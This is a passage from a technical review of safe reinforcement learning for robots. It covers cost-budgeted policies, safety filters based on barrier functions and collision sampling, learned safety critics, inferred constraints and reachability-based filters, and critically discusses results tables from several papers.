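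The policy receives the current state, the history of rewards and costs from earlier episodes, and the budget remaining in the current episode. It learns by trial and error in simulation, where it can exceed the budget, so it gets practice acting with a negative remaining budget, unlike policies trained on records.

Training covers K episodes in a row at each simulated site, and the expected cost of every episode must stay within the budget d. A separate multiplier for each episode made training unstable, and one ordinary multiplier would push costs down even in episodes that are already within budget. SCARED therefore penalises only the excess and maximises

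Σ G_k − λ Σ max(0, C_k − d),

where G_k and C_k are the expected reward and cost of episode k. The multiplier λ follows the most expensive episode:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (max C_k − d)).

Moeini and colleagues prove that if these updates converge, the policy earns the highest reward possible within the limit, but they don't prove that the updates converge. The theorem also describes an ideal solution to the constrained problem, so it doesn't guarantee that a policy trained at some sites will be safe at others.

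They therefore tested the policy at sites quite unlike those in training. In one task, a robot crosses a nine-by-nine grid with 25 obstacles. It perceives only its own position, so it discovers an obstacle by stepping on it, at a cost of 1. The goals and obstacles were mostly near the centre in training and near the edges in the tests. Two other tasks used the same idea with simulated wheeled robots, and in another two, walking robots had to move at speeds left out of training.

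In all five tasks, cost fell and reward rose as the robot completed more episodes. The policy earned more reward with larger budgets, and nearly all episodes stayed within budget. The comparison methods did less well. One that updated its parameters at the new site earned more reward on the speed tasks but didn't reduce its violations. Another in-context method, which learned by imitating the training histories of a safe learning algorithm, did fairly well on the grid, but on one of the walking robots its cost rose and its reward fell over successive episodes.

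The budgets in the grid tests ran from 1 to 10, within the range used in training, so the tests show adaptation to new layouts rather than to new limits. The method also needs a long memory, and it did poorly on the grid when its record was cut from 1,500 steps to 150 steps (about five full episodes). A robot that discovers obstacles only by hitting them must also be able to withstand some collisions, so this kind of learning is better suited to tasks where mistakes cause small, repairable damage than to those where a single mistake could be catastrophic.

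### When the site keeps changing

The methods described so far assume that the new site stays the same while the policy adapts. If traffic gets heavier or a sensor degrades, a limit that was appropriate at first may become too loose. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) proposes a safety layer, LILAC+, that forecasts such changes and tightens the limits in advance.

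LILAC+ describes the current conditions, or context, by a few quantities, which in the driving test are traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and sensor noise. A simple model predicts the context H steps ahead. The speed of adaptation required, v_req, is the distance between the predicted context and the present one, divided by H. The layer compares this with an estimate of the speed the system can manage, v_cap:

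ρ = v_req / v_cap.

A ratio above 1 means conditions may change faster than the system can safely adapt. LILAC+ then requires larger gaps between cars, for instance, or rules out actions that lead towards situations it predicts will become dangerous.

The ratio also affects how fast the system may spend its cost budget. With a remaining budget B and N steps to go, the most that any one step may cost is

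τ = (B / N) / (1 + aR + b max(0, ρ − 1)),

where R is the predicted risk and a and b are weights. Suppose the budget is 10 with 100 steps left, and a, b and R are all 1. At a ratio of 1 or less, a step may cost 0.05. At a ratio of 3, it may cost only 0.025. If the policy proposes an action that breaks any of the current limits, the layer substitutes one that doesn't.

Tomashevskiy tested LILAC+ on a simulated car merging onto a motorway under strong changes in conditions. The table gives averages over 30 runs. A violation is a time step in which the car breaks a safety rule.

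| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No safety limits | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed limits | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed limits alone prevented 97 per cent of the violations. LILAC+ prevented about two thirds of the rest and reduced the reward by a further 8 per cent. Removing any of its parts increased the number of violations.

This was a favourable test because the layer read the current traffic conditions directly from the simulator. A real car would have to infer them from its sensors and might recognise a change too late. The estimate of v_cap is also questionable. Tomashevskiy defines it as the largest recent change in context from which the safety layer recovered without using its fallback action. That is a distance, whereas v_req is a distance divided by time. Taken literally, this definition means that with H = 10, a predicted change twice as large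 as any the system had recovered from would give a ratio of only 0.2, and this part of the layer wouldn't tighten anything.

The safety argument for LILAC+ holds only if the forecasts are accurate, the limits correctly describe what is dangerous, and at least one action is permitted at every moment. A car boxed in by traffic may have no permitted action.

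## Correcting a transferred policy's actions on site

The layer in LILAC+ that replaces forbidden actions is a safety filter. The policy proposes an action, and the filter approves, changes or replaces it before the machine moves. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical filter into a monitor that measures how close the system is to danger, a fallback controller that supplies safe actions, and a rule for when and how to intervene.

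A filter lets every site run the same policy while keeping its own limits in a separate component. Operators can change a limit without retraining the policy or disclosing the limit to other sites, as they can with a budget input.

### Barrier functions

Many filters rely on a control barrier function. This is a function h of the state that is positive inside a safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter allows an action in state s only if the next state s′ satisfies

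h(s′) ≥ α h(s),

where α is at least 0 and less than 1. With α = 0.8, h may shrink by at most 20 per cent per step. After k steps it is still at least 0.8^k times its starting value, so it never becomes negative. For h to count as a control barrier function, every state in the safe region must have at least one available action that meets this condition.

Suppose a robot is 2 m from a wall and the site requires a margin of 0.5 m. Let h be the distance to the wall minus the margin, which gives 1.5 m. If the policy proposes to move 0.5 m towards the wall, h would fall to 1.0 m, but the rule requires at least 1.2 m. The filter therefore cuts the move to 0.3 m. At a site with a margin of 1 m, h is 1.0 m in the same position, and the filter limits the same policy to a move of 0.2 m without any retraining.

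A filter can correct an action by projection, that is, by choosing the permitted action closest to the proposed one. If the robot at the first site proposes to move 0.5 m towards the wall and 0.4 m along it, projection shortens the movement towards the wall to 0.3 m and leaves the movement along it unchanged. With a single constraint of this kind, a short formula gives the corrected action. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to filter the actions of thousands of simulated robots at once.

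Action masking instead limits the policy's choice to safe actions. One version, ray masking, shortens the proposed move without changing its direction. If the robot can move at most 0.5 m per step and the safe limit in some direction is 0.3 m, ray masking multiplies every move in that direction by 0.6. A proposed move of 0.5 m becomes 0.3 m, and one of 0.2 m becomes 0.12 m, even though 0.2 m was already safe. Ray masking therefore slows a robot down as it approaches an obstacle, whereas projection changes only unsafe moves.

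Both methods need to predict s′, so the filter needs a model of its own site's dynamics. Suppose the floor at the first site slopes, so that the robot slides 5 cm closer to the wall at every step, and the filter doesn't account for this. If the policy keeps steering toward the wall, the robot breaks the 0.5 m margin at the ninth step and settles about 25 cm from the wall.

### Stopping distance

The function h in this example depends only on the robot's position. That is enough for a slow robot that can stop after any step, but a robot with momentum may still be outside the margin when it can no longer stop in time. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, distinguishes a candidate barrier function, which has only been proposed, from a valid one, for which a suitable action has been shown always to exist within the machine's real limits. According to Kim, researchers often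 skip this step, so their safety theorem proves only that the robot is safe if such an action always exists.

A robot moving at speed v that can brake at a rate u needs v²/(2u) to stop. At 1.5 m/s with braking of 1 m/s², it needs about 1.1 m, which fits within the 1.5 m available in the example. On a wet floor where it brakes half as hard, it needs 2.25 m, so no filter can prevent the violation. A barrier function valid at one site can therefore fail at another with the same margin. The operator of the wet site would have to include the speed in h, so that the filter slows the robot to about 1.2 m/s by the time 1.5 m remains, or set a lower speed limit everywhere.

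Kim simulated a disc-shaped robot among ten obstacles, with 100 trials for each setting. When the robot could change its velocity instantly, it never collided, even with a crude filter that only checked whether the next position was free. When it could control only its acceleration, it collided in 87 to 93 per cent of trials with the same filter. A barrier function designed for momentum prevented all collisions when Kim set it to slow the robot early, but with its most aggressive settings the robot collided in up to 82 per cent of trials.

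Many experiments with robot arms assume that each joint moves at exactly the commanded speed. Such an arm can avoid fixed obstacles by not moving, so Kim considers these experiments weak evidence about machines with momentum.

Moving obstacles are difficult even for a robot without momentum. In another simulation, Kim trained a policy to cross a crowd and tested it in 500 episodes with 20 moving obstacles. A filter cut the collision rate from 19.4 to 10.8 per cent. Kim suggests that the remaining collisions may occur because several obstacles impose conflicting constraints and because the filter acts only at fixed intervals.

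### One filter for different arms

Someone usually has to design or train a filter for each robot. Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *X-Safe*, avoid most of this work for robot arms by testing possible movements in a simulator while the arm is running. They describe each pose of the arm by its joint angles, so the pose of a seven-joint arm is a point in a seven-dimensional space. Before each move, the filter does the following:

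1. Take the small box of poses that the arm can reach in one step.
2. Draw 1,024 random poses from it, plus a few near the present and proposed poses.
3. Place a simulated copy of the arm in each pose and count how many touch an object or another part of the arm.
4. If few enough collide, accept the region. Otherwise, search from the colliding poses back towards the present one for the last free pose, cut off the space beyond it with a flat boundary, and return to step 2.
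5. Shorten the proposed move by ray masking so that it ends inside the region.

If no region passes within 12 rounds, a fallback controller moves the arm towards the middle of the last region, away from the obstacles. The method for growing these regions comes from motion planning. Werner, Cohn and colleagues (2024) showed in *Faster Algorithms for Growing Collision-Free Convex Polytopes in Robot Configuration Space* that testing many random poses in parallel made the method about ten times faster than an earlier one. They looked for large regions in which to plan whole movements, whereas X-Safe needs only a small region around the arm.

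To use the filter on another arm, a developer supplies that arm's description file and the largest step allowed for its joints. Beaudin and colleagues otherwise used the same settings for their two robot arms, a Franka Panda and a UFactory xArm7.

Beaudin and colleagues compared X-Safe with an earlier filter, *RAIL* (2024), on a simulated Franka arm that had to pick a can out of a cluttered bin and drop it into another. RAIL uses a simplified model of the arm to calculate where it could go and corrects movements that might lead to a collision. They tested each method in 200 episodes of at most 2,000 steps.

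| Method | Success | Time steps in collision | Average length in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.3% | 31.3% | 911 |
| RAIL | 53.2% | 0.8% | 1,245 |
| X-Safe | 66.4% | 0.04% | 1,057 |

X-Safe nearly eliminated collisions and reduced success by about a third as much as RAIL did. (The paper's text gives X-Safe's collision rate as 0.02 per cent instead of 0.04, a negligible difference in practice.) X-Safe changed the action in 54 per cent of time steps, compared with 23 per cent for RAIL, because ray masking also shortens moves that were already safe. *RAIL* reports a collision rate of zero in simulation and on real robots, so the 0.8 per cent measured for RAIL in this comparison may depend on the setup. *RAIL* also reports that filtering sometimes improved performance.

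The hardware test is closer to a real transfer. Beaudin and colleagues trained a camera-based policy for the xArm7 on 100 demonstrations without an obstacle, then put a cylinder in the arm's usual path. They ran each setting 25 times.

| Setting | Success | Runs with a collision | Average time of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacle, no filter | 64% | not applicable | 49 s |
| Obstacle, no filter | 52% | 100% | 54 s |
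| Obstacle, X-Safe | 44% | 0% | 97 s |

The fall in success from 52 to 44 per cent is a difference of two runs and could easily be due to chance. The unfiltered arm also hit the cylinder in every run counted as a success. The filter's clearest drawback is that successful runs took almost twice as long. The filtered arm had no collisions in 25 runs, but its true collision rate could still be as high as 11 per cent.

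### What the sample bound guarantees

X-Safe's theorem limits how much of an accepted region can be in collision. With a confidence of 1 − δ, the colliding fraction is at most ε. Beaudin and colleagues set δ to 0.005 and ε to 0.02, so they want to be 99.5 per cent sure that at most 2 per cent of the region is unsafe. The theorem requires

M ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / (ε τ²)

samples, where τ determines how strict the test is. With τ at 0.5, as in the experiments, this comes to about 2,120 samples, but they used 1,024. According to the formula, that many samples guarantee only that at most about 4.1 per cent of the region is unsafe.

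The formula is conservative, which reduces the effect of the shortfall. With a τ of 0.5, the test accepts up to 10 collisions among 1,024 samples. A region exactly 2 per cent unsafe would pass about 0.8 per cent of the time, which isn't far above the intended 0.5 per cent. However, X-Safe may test up to 12 regions for each move, and every test is another chance for an unsafe region to pass.

Even a guarantee that the arm had at most a 2 per cent chance of colliding at each step would be weak in practice, because it would allow about 20 collisions in an episode of 1,000 steps. The measured rate on the Franka arm was about 50 times lower, so the tests support X-Safe more strongly than its theorem does.

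The theorem also does not show where in the region the unsafe poses are. Beaudin and colleagues convert the unsafe fraction into a probability of collision by assuming that the policy is equally likely to choose any point in the region, but a policy that reaches for a can between two boxes keeps choosing points near the boxes. The extra samples near the proposed pose help with this. The filter also stopped a human operator who deliberately steered the xArm7 towards obstacles, but the paper gives no collision rate for that test.

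X-Safe also has to know the position and size of every object in the scene. In 20 further runs, a camera estimated the cylinder's position, the filter treated the cylinder as 2 mm larger to allow for errors, and the arm did not touch it. Objects may move as long as the filter's simulated scene is kept up to date, but the method doesn't cover people moving nearby. Limits such as not spilling a liquid would need a different test that is just as fast.

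### Steering the arm behind the hand

Some policies are easy to share between robots because they control only the position and angle of the gripper. Developers can even train them with a handheld gripper and no robot. Such a policy has no information about the arm it will run on, so it may guide the gripper safely past an obstacle while the arm's elbow hits it.

*EmbodiSteer* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) corrects a policy's movement while the policy is still generating it, without retraining the policy. The policy is a diffusion model, so it produces a movement in stages. After each stage, EmbodiSteer translates the unfinished movement into joint angles for the arm at the new site. If any part of the arm would come too close to an obstacle, EmbodiSteer changes the joint angles slightly, keeping the gripper as close as possible to its intended path. The next stage starts from the corrected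 movement, so the policy can adapt the rest of its plan.

Wang and colleagues trained policies for three tasks without obstacles, then ran them on nine simulated arms with obstacles in the way. Without obstacles, the average success rate was 90 per cent.

| Method, with obstacles | Success | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 36.0% | 56.8% |
| Best of several proposed movements | 37.7% | 53.1% |
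| One projection after generation | 57.2% | 18.3% |
| EmbodiSteer | 63.3% | 11.7% |

A conventional projection at the end brought most of the improvement, and correcting at every stage raised the success rate by about 6 more points. On two real arms with obstacles, EmbodiSteer reduced collisions from 58 to 4 in 60 trials and raised successes from 25 to 47. Without obstacles, the same policies succeeded in 49 of 60 trials.

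EmbodiSteer doesn't guarantee that a movement is free of collisions, because it relies on a local approximation of the distance to obstacles, limits the size of each correction and reacts only when the arm comes close to something. Strong corrections can also push the arm into situations missing from the policy's training data. In simulation, corrected policies succeeded more often when the training data contained more demonstrations or more varied ones, so developers can use such data to prepare a shared policy for filters they have never seen.

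### From a total budget to a limit on each step

Barrier functions and collision tests suit limits on where a system may go, but a site may instead have a cost budget for a whole run. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) turns such a budget into a limit on each action, using a simpler version of the rule in LILAC+. The limit τ is again the remaining budget divided by the remaining steps, but it is adjusted only by a factor g, which is at most 1 and falls when traffic is dense or changes suddenly.

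If every step of a run obeys this rule, the run can't exceed its budget, so the rule limits the cost of every run, not just the average. The guarantee assumes that the filter predicts costs correctly and that an action with a cost of at most τ is always available.

The formula doesn't make the filter stricter as the system uses up its budget, although Tomashevskiy describes the filter that way. If a step uses no more than its share of the budget, at least as large a share remains for each later step, so with g fixed the limit can only stay the same or rise. It tightens only if g falls or an action uses more of the budget than the filter predicted.

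Suppose the budget is 10 for 100 steps and g is 1. The filter allows a cost of up to 0.1 at the first step. If the first 90 steps have no cost, it allows up to 1 at each of the last ten. If a collision has a cost of 1, the filter would then allow a collision at every remaining step. An operator could prevent this by also setting a fixed ceiling on τ.

Tomashevskiy tested the filter on four simulated driving tasks, each under four levels of change in traffic. The cost measured how close the car came to other vehicles. Adding the filter to an ordinary trained policy reduced the average collision rate from 8.2 to 0.7 per cent, and the reduction on each task was between 84 and 96 per cent. The comparison policy had no filter, so these results don't show whether the budget rule works better than a fixed limit on each step. When no action met the limit, the car took the one with the lowest predicted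 risk, so the guarantee didn't necessarily hold in these tests.

Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *ProSh*, also track a remaining risk budget but don't need a model of the site. A network trained to predict future cost restricts the policy's action probabilities so that the expected cost stays within the budget. Their bound again covers only the average cost, and it depends on the network's accuracy.

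### Filters that block the task

A filter can keep a robot safe and still prevent it from doing its job. One cause is deadlock, in which the policy keeps proposing a forbidden move and the filter keeps stopping the robot. When Beaudin and colleagues replaced X-Safe's fallback on the Franka arm with one that simply stopped, the success rate fell from 66 to 44 per cent because the arm got stuck near obstacles. The drop was this large even though X-Safe used its fallback in only about 4 per cent of time steps.

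Moving the arm away from an obstacle doesn't always prevent failure. In the hardware test with the cylinder, the remaining failures came from a livelock, in which the fallback repeatedly moved the arm away from the cylinder and the policy moved it back until the run failed. The policy had no record of the interventions, and nothing prompted it to try another route.

Filters can also misjudge the actions a policy proposes. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, studied this with a robot arm that had to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. Spilling is hard to define with a formula, so people labelled camera images as safe or failed, and a network learned a safety score from the labels. Another network learned to predict how safe the robot could remain after a given action.

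Nakamura and colleagues found that the usual way of training such a filter made its score jump from safe to unsafe at the point of failure. As a result, the score didn't distinguish a slightly risky action from a very safe one until it was almost too late to prevent failure. They corrected this with a training penalty that makes the score change gradually.

The second fault was in the training data. The network that evaluates actions normally learns from the movements of a cautious safety policy, which may never grasp the bag, but at the new site it has to evaluate the movements of the policy that does the task. Nakamura and colleagues therefore took half of the training data from each policy. In a test with a deliberately unsafe lifting motion, a filter trained without this mix moved the arm erratically and let it spill sweets in 20 per cent of trials.

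They then compared the complete method with a conventional filter that switches to the safety policy whenever it predicts danger. Each setting had 60 trials, split between three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switches to the safety policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| New method | 0% | 20% | 80% |

With the conventional filter, the robot stalled whenever it would otherwise have spilled, so it was safer but no more useful. The new method more than doubled the success rate. It did worst from one starting position, where the robot still stalled in 60 per cent of trials because the corrections sometimes moved it into situations its policy had not learned to handle. Nakamura and colleagues point out that the filter has no formal guarantee, since it depends entirely on learned networks.

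This problem is likely to affect shared policies in particular. If the operators trained a site's filter before the policy arrived, or if the policy changes with every round of federated training, the filter may receive actions unlike those in its training data. The operators would then have to retest the filter with each new version of the policy, even if nothing at the site had changed. A filter learned at one site can also be used on other robots, but it may have the same weakness there.

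### Training with the filter

Keeping the filter active during training can reduce conflicts, because the policy learns to work with it. Yang and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. They trained the robot with a filter, with a penalty for proposing actions that needed correction, or with both. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal in 1,000 random environments.

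| Safety measures in training | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | not tested | 51.4% |
| Penalty | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

A policy trained with only the filter came to depend on it. When Yang and colleagues removed the filter, the policy did worse than one trained without any safety measures. A developer who shares such a policy should therefore tell the receiving sites that it needs a filter, because they can't tell this from its excellent results.

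The penalty accounts for most of the success without a filter. Training with the filter as well made almost no difference under normal conditions, but when the robot's movements were noisy, success was 91.7 per cent with both and 87.6 per cent with the penalty alone. Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot with both measures, and it avoided obstacles and climbed stairs in the real world without a filter. These included stairs 30 cm high that a robot trained with neither measure failed to climb.

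They present the ability to work without a filter as an advantage, since real sensors are noisy and robots have limited computing power. Keeping the filter is safer for transfer between sites, because the policy has learned the margins used in training and a site with a larger margin would still need the filter to correct the policy's actions.

Training with a filter can also make learning harder. If the filter replaces many different unsafe proposals with the same safe action, they all have the same outcome, and the policy can't learn which of them was closest to being acceptable. Cao and colleagues address this with AutoSafe, which mixes the policy's action with that of a proven safe controller:

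executed action = (1 − λ) × policy's action + λ × safe action.

The safe controller's weight λ is 0 well inside the safe region and rises smoothly to 1 at the edge, where the controller has full control. Training also adjusts how sharply λ rises. Halfway to the edge, λ is 0.38 at the gentlest setting and nearly 0 at the sharpest. The policy's action still has some influence until the edge, so the policy keeps learning from the results of its actions.

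Mixing two acceptable actions can produce an unsafe one, as with the robots that pass an obstacle on opposite sides. AutoSafe's protection therefore comes from the safe controller taking over completely at the edge, and that controller has to be valid for the site.

Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with a conventional filter that switches abruptly to the same safe controller. On a simulated quadrotor, AutoSafe had no violations during training and an average return of 741, while the conventional filter had 50 violations and a return of 17.5. The conventional filter did about as well as AutoSafe on a simpler task, controlling blood glucose. AutoSafe also trained a real cart to balance a pole, with the policy running on a small onboard computer.

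The same design can handle limits that change during a run. The developers calculate the safe controller and its safe region in advance, and a formula then adjusts the region when a new constraint appears. In simulation, a cart reached its target while two moving obstacles narrowed the track, and a quadrotor flew around obstacles placed at random. Cao and colleagues show successful example runs but no failure rates. A new site would still need its own model of the machine's dynamics, because the safe controller and its region depend on that model.

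## Sharing knowledge of what is unsafe

Each site needs its own model of its machine's dynamics, but some knowledge about danger is less specific to one machine. If a robot has learned that a bottle falls over when brushed by its arm, a different arm doing a different job could use that lesson. Researchers have therefore tried to transfer learned predictions of danger between tasks and robots, either instead of the task policy or alongside it.

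### Safety critics

An early form is the safety critic of Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*. This is a network that estimates how likely a robot is to fail later if it takes action a in state s. The robot first practises where failures do little harm, for example in a simulator. Its only safety information is a signal I(s), which is 1 if it has just failed, such as by falling over, and 0 otherwise. The critic learns to satisfy

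Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ E[ Q(s′, a′) ],

which passes the risk of a failure back to the steps that led to it. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a fall that is certain to happen in 20 steps has a value of only 0.12.

On the new task, the robot samples several actions from its policy and discards those whose estimated risk is above a threshold. If none passes, it takes the least risky one. Training also penalises risky actions, with the penalty weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, so that the policy proposes fewer of them.

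The estimate depends on what the robot does after the first action. A critic trained on all the practice data would rate even careful actions as dangerous, because clumsy ones often followed them early in training. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore trained the critic on the behaviour of a policy it was already restricting.

All the tests were in simulation. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the robot fell in 1 per cent of episodes while learning. A four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 m/s learned to walk at 0.4 m/s and fell about 5 per cent of the time, a third as often as without the critic. A robot hand that had to turn a cube dropped it less often with the critic but did worse at the task. The threshold controlled how much risk the robot took. At 0.05 the navigating robot walked around the pits, and at 0.2 it crossed the bridge.

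The safety proof assumes that the critic is exact and that the practice data cover every state and action the robot meets later. The critic's estimates are also based on the dynamics of the practice environment. The method still worked when Srinivasan and colleagues increased the friction of the walking robot's feet, but the proof doesn't cover such a change.

### Constraints inferred from demonstrations

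A safety critic needs failures to learn from. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) instead inferred the rules from demonstrations by an expert that never broke them. If the expert could earn more reward by taking a shortcut but never does, the shortcut is probably forbidden.

Their method trains a network to output values close to 1 for permitted actions and close to 0 for forbidden ones. Each round first trains a policy to maximize reward within the current constraints, then lowers the network's output for actions that the policy takes and the expert doesn't. A penalty limits the number of constraints, because a network that marked everything the expert hadn't done as forbidden would also fit the demonstrations.

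The researchers inferred a constraint from a simulated four-legged robot, the "Ant", which never went more than 3 units behind its starting point even though walking backwards was easier. They then imposed the constraint on an Ant with two disabled legs and on a simple "Point" robot that had to move in a circle. Both robots performed about as well as an expert that was given the constraint. Constraints from two comparison methods also prevented violations, but they forbade so much that the robots earned less reward than robots trained without any constraint.

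To transfer to the Point robot, Anwar and colleagues had to retrain the constraint network using only the Ant's position, because the network's other inputs were specific to the Ant's body. A rule about location is easy to express for both robots, but a rule about knee angle cannot be applied to a robot without legs.

### When failure becomes unavoidable

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method from control theory for working out when a system can no longer avoid failure. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) compares it with control barrier functions. The method starts from a safety margin h(s), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative once a failure has occurred. From this it calculates V(s), the smallest margin the system will ever have if it does everything it can to stay safe from state s onwards.

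If action a leads from state s to state f(s, a), V satisfies

V(s) = min( h(s), max_a V(f(s, a)) ).

The safety margin is smallest either now, when it is h(s), or later, after the robot takes the best available action. If V(s) is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does, even if h(s) is still positive. The states where V is zero or more form the largest set in which the robot can stay safe indefinitely.

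In an invented example, a robot is either clear of a shelf (margin 2), near it (margin 1) or in contact with it (margin −1). When clear, it can wait or approach. When near, a robot with good brakes can either back off or drive on into the shelf, but a robot with weak brakes slides into the shelf whatever it does. Contact is permanent. Starting with V = h and applying the equation repeatedly until nothing changes gives V.

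| State | Margin h | V with good brakes | V with weak brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Near | 1 | min(1, max(2, −1)) = 1 | min(1, −1) = −1 |
| Contact | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The shelf and the margins are the same for both robots, but V differs in the middle row. A filter has to stop the robot with weak brakes from approaching at all, although being near the shelf is not itself a failure. The filter typically lets the task policy act if the next state's V is at least zero, and otherwise takes the action that leads to the highest V. Wang and colleagues show the same effect for a simulated car on a race track, where the safe set shrinks away from the edges as speed rises because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn.

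For systems with only a few state variables, a computer can calculate V on a grid. The grid grows exponentially with the number of variables, so for robots with many joints and cameras, researchers train a network to approximate V. They usually use a discounted version of the equation:

V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ min( h(s), max_a V(f(s, a)) ).

Discounting makes training more stable but makes the filter give too little weight to distant failures. If the margin is 1 at every step until an unavoidable collision with a margin of −1, the discounted value k steps before the collision is 1 − 2γ^k. With γ = 0.9, the value stays positive until six steps before the collision, so a filter that intervenes only when the value is negative would react too late.

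### What a demonstration reveals about the demonstrator

Reachability also explains what constraint inference learns. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) point out that a safe expert never enters a state where V is negative, because failure would then be unavoidable. Its demonstrations therefore look the same whether its rule is "don't hit the tree" or "don't get into a state from which you will hit the tree". They prove that an ideal algorithm recovers the broader rule if the expert's behaviour covers all the states in which it can stay safe. The recovered constraint thus depends on the expert's dynamics.

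They checked this with demonstrations by two simulated cars driving around a circular obstacle. One car could change its speed and direction about twice as strongly as the other. The inferred constraints resembled the sets of states with negative V that they had calculated separately. The less agile car's set was larger.

If a more agile car learns under a constraint inferred from a less agile one, it will avoid states that it could handle safely. In the opposite direction, the behaviour of a very agile expert reveals little more than the position of the obstacle. The less agile car can still learn safe behaviour if it trains with the resulting constraint over whole runs, because it then learns to turn earlier. The same constraint would fail as a filter that checks only one step ahead. In the shelf example, the constraint inferred from the robot with good brakes forbids only contact, so such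 a filter would let the robot with weak brakes approach the shelf and slide into it.

According to Qadri and colleagues, earlier experiments mostly used agile robots, which hid this problem. They suggest learning constraints from several robots with different dynamics and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid. The result should match the obstacle itself more closely, but they have not tested this.

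### One safety network for five robots

Because V depends on the robot's body, different robots can share one network for V only if the network takes the body as an input. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained such a network for two-armed robots, together with a shared safe policy that takes over when the network predicts danger.

CrossSafe represents a robot as a list with one entry for each moving link, so the same networks can handle arms with six or seven joints. Each entry contains the link's position, orientation and velocity, and camera information about its surroundings. The network uses the distance and direction of each part of the scene. It gives every link a safety score for the proposed movement, and the overall score is close to the lowest of these. If the overall score is negative, the safe policy replaces the proposed movement with its own choice of movement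 for each joint. CrossSafe processes the images and basic robot data with part of HoloBrain-0, an existing robot model that the researchers left unchanged.

The researchers tested CrossSafe in simulation on five robots and five tasks, such as stacking two bowls, with a drinks box placed in the arms' path. The controller performing the tasks planned its movements without accounting for the box. They trained five versions of CrossSafe, each on four of the robots, and tested every version on all five, with 50 episodes for each task and robot. The table gives percentages of episodes. "Seen" robots were in the training set, and "unseen" robots were not.

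| Robot | Collisions: no filter | Collisions: seen | Collisions: unseen | Success: no filter | Success: seen | Success: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4 | 13.3 | 44.4 | 24.0 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| ARX-X5 | 75.2 | 42.5 | 40.0 | 32.8 | 27.9 | 30.0 |
| Franka-Panda | 66.0 | 57.1 | 60.4 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 45.2 |
| Piper | 51.6 | 29.3 | 56.0 | 26.8 | 22.6 | 29.2 |
| UR5-WSG | 61.2 | 56.9 | 48.4 | 37.2 | 37.6 | 38.8 |
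| Average | 64.1 | 39.8 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 23.7 | 29.4 |

On average, the filter prevented more than a third of collisions on robots seen in training and about a fifth on unseen robots. Average contact force, counting episodes without a collision as zero, fell from 180 newtons to 114 on seen robots and 103 on unseen ones. In episodes with a collision, the force averaged about 280 newtons without the filter. With the filter, it averaged 285 on seen robots and 207 on unseen ones, so contact was gentler only on unseen robots. But unseen robots still collided in half of their episodes, which few sites could accept.

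Individual robots differed widely from the average. When Piper was left out of training, it collided more often with the filter than without it. The increase of 4.4 percentage points, or 11 episodes out of 250, could be chance, but there is no sign that the filter protected Piper. When Piper was in the training set, its collision rate fell to 29.3 per cent, so experience with that robot was important. In contrast, ARX-X5 and UR5-WSG had fewer collisions when they were left out. Each figure for an unseen robot comes from a single trained version, so some of the variation probably comes from differences between training runs.

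Aloha-AgileX had by far the lowest collision rate of the seen robots, but its success rate fell from 24 to 2.2 per cent. The filter seems to have made this robot safer mainly by preventing it from completing its tasks.

Franka-Panda was the hardest test of transfer because it has seven joints per arm and the other robots have six. The full CrossSafe filter reduced its collision rate only slightly, from 66.0 to 60.4 per cent, but three simpler versions increased it, to between 66.4 and 79.2 per cent. These versions left out either the extra information about the links, the distances and directions to the scene, or both. Averaged over all five unseen robots, the simpler versions did about as well as the full one, with collision rates between 49.7 and 53.4 per cent.

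Training on more robots seemed to help. On unseen robots, versions trained on four robots had a collision rate of 49.8 per cent and a success rate of 29.4 per cent, compared with 54.4 and 27.0 per cent for versions trained on one. The difference in collisions is smaller than the spread between versions, about 8 points in both groups. The versions trained on four robots also started with four times as many recorded runs, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of variety from that of more data.

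Tabbara and colleagues note that CrossSafe has no formal guarantee and that they have not tested it on real robots. The robots treated as unseen may have appeared in HoloBrain-0's original training data. Speed would also be an obstacle on real hardware, because the simulated robots made a decision every 40 milliseconds and CrossSafe took 73 milliseconds to compute one on the researchers' graphics processor. Its discount factor was 0.9, so in the earlier example with constant margins it would detect an unavoidable collision only about a quarter of a second in advance. This short warning may account for some of the remaining collisions.

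### Choosing the constraint at run time

CrossSafe changes the robot's body but keeps the constraint the same. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a filter that works on one robot and takes the constraint as an input, much as a budget-conditioned task policy takes a cost budget. The user supplies a photograph of the outcome to avoid, such as objects lying in a forbidden part of a table.

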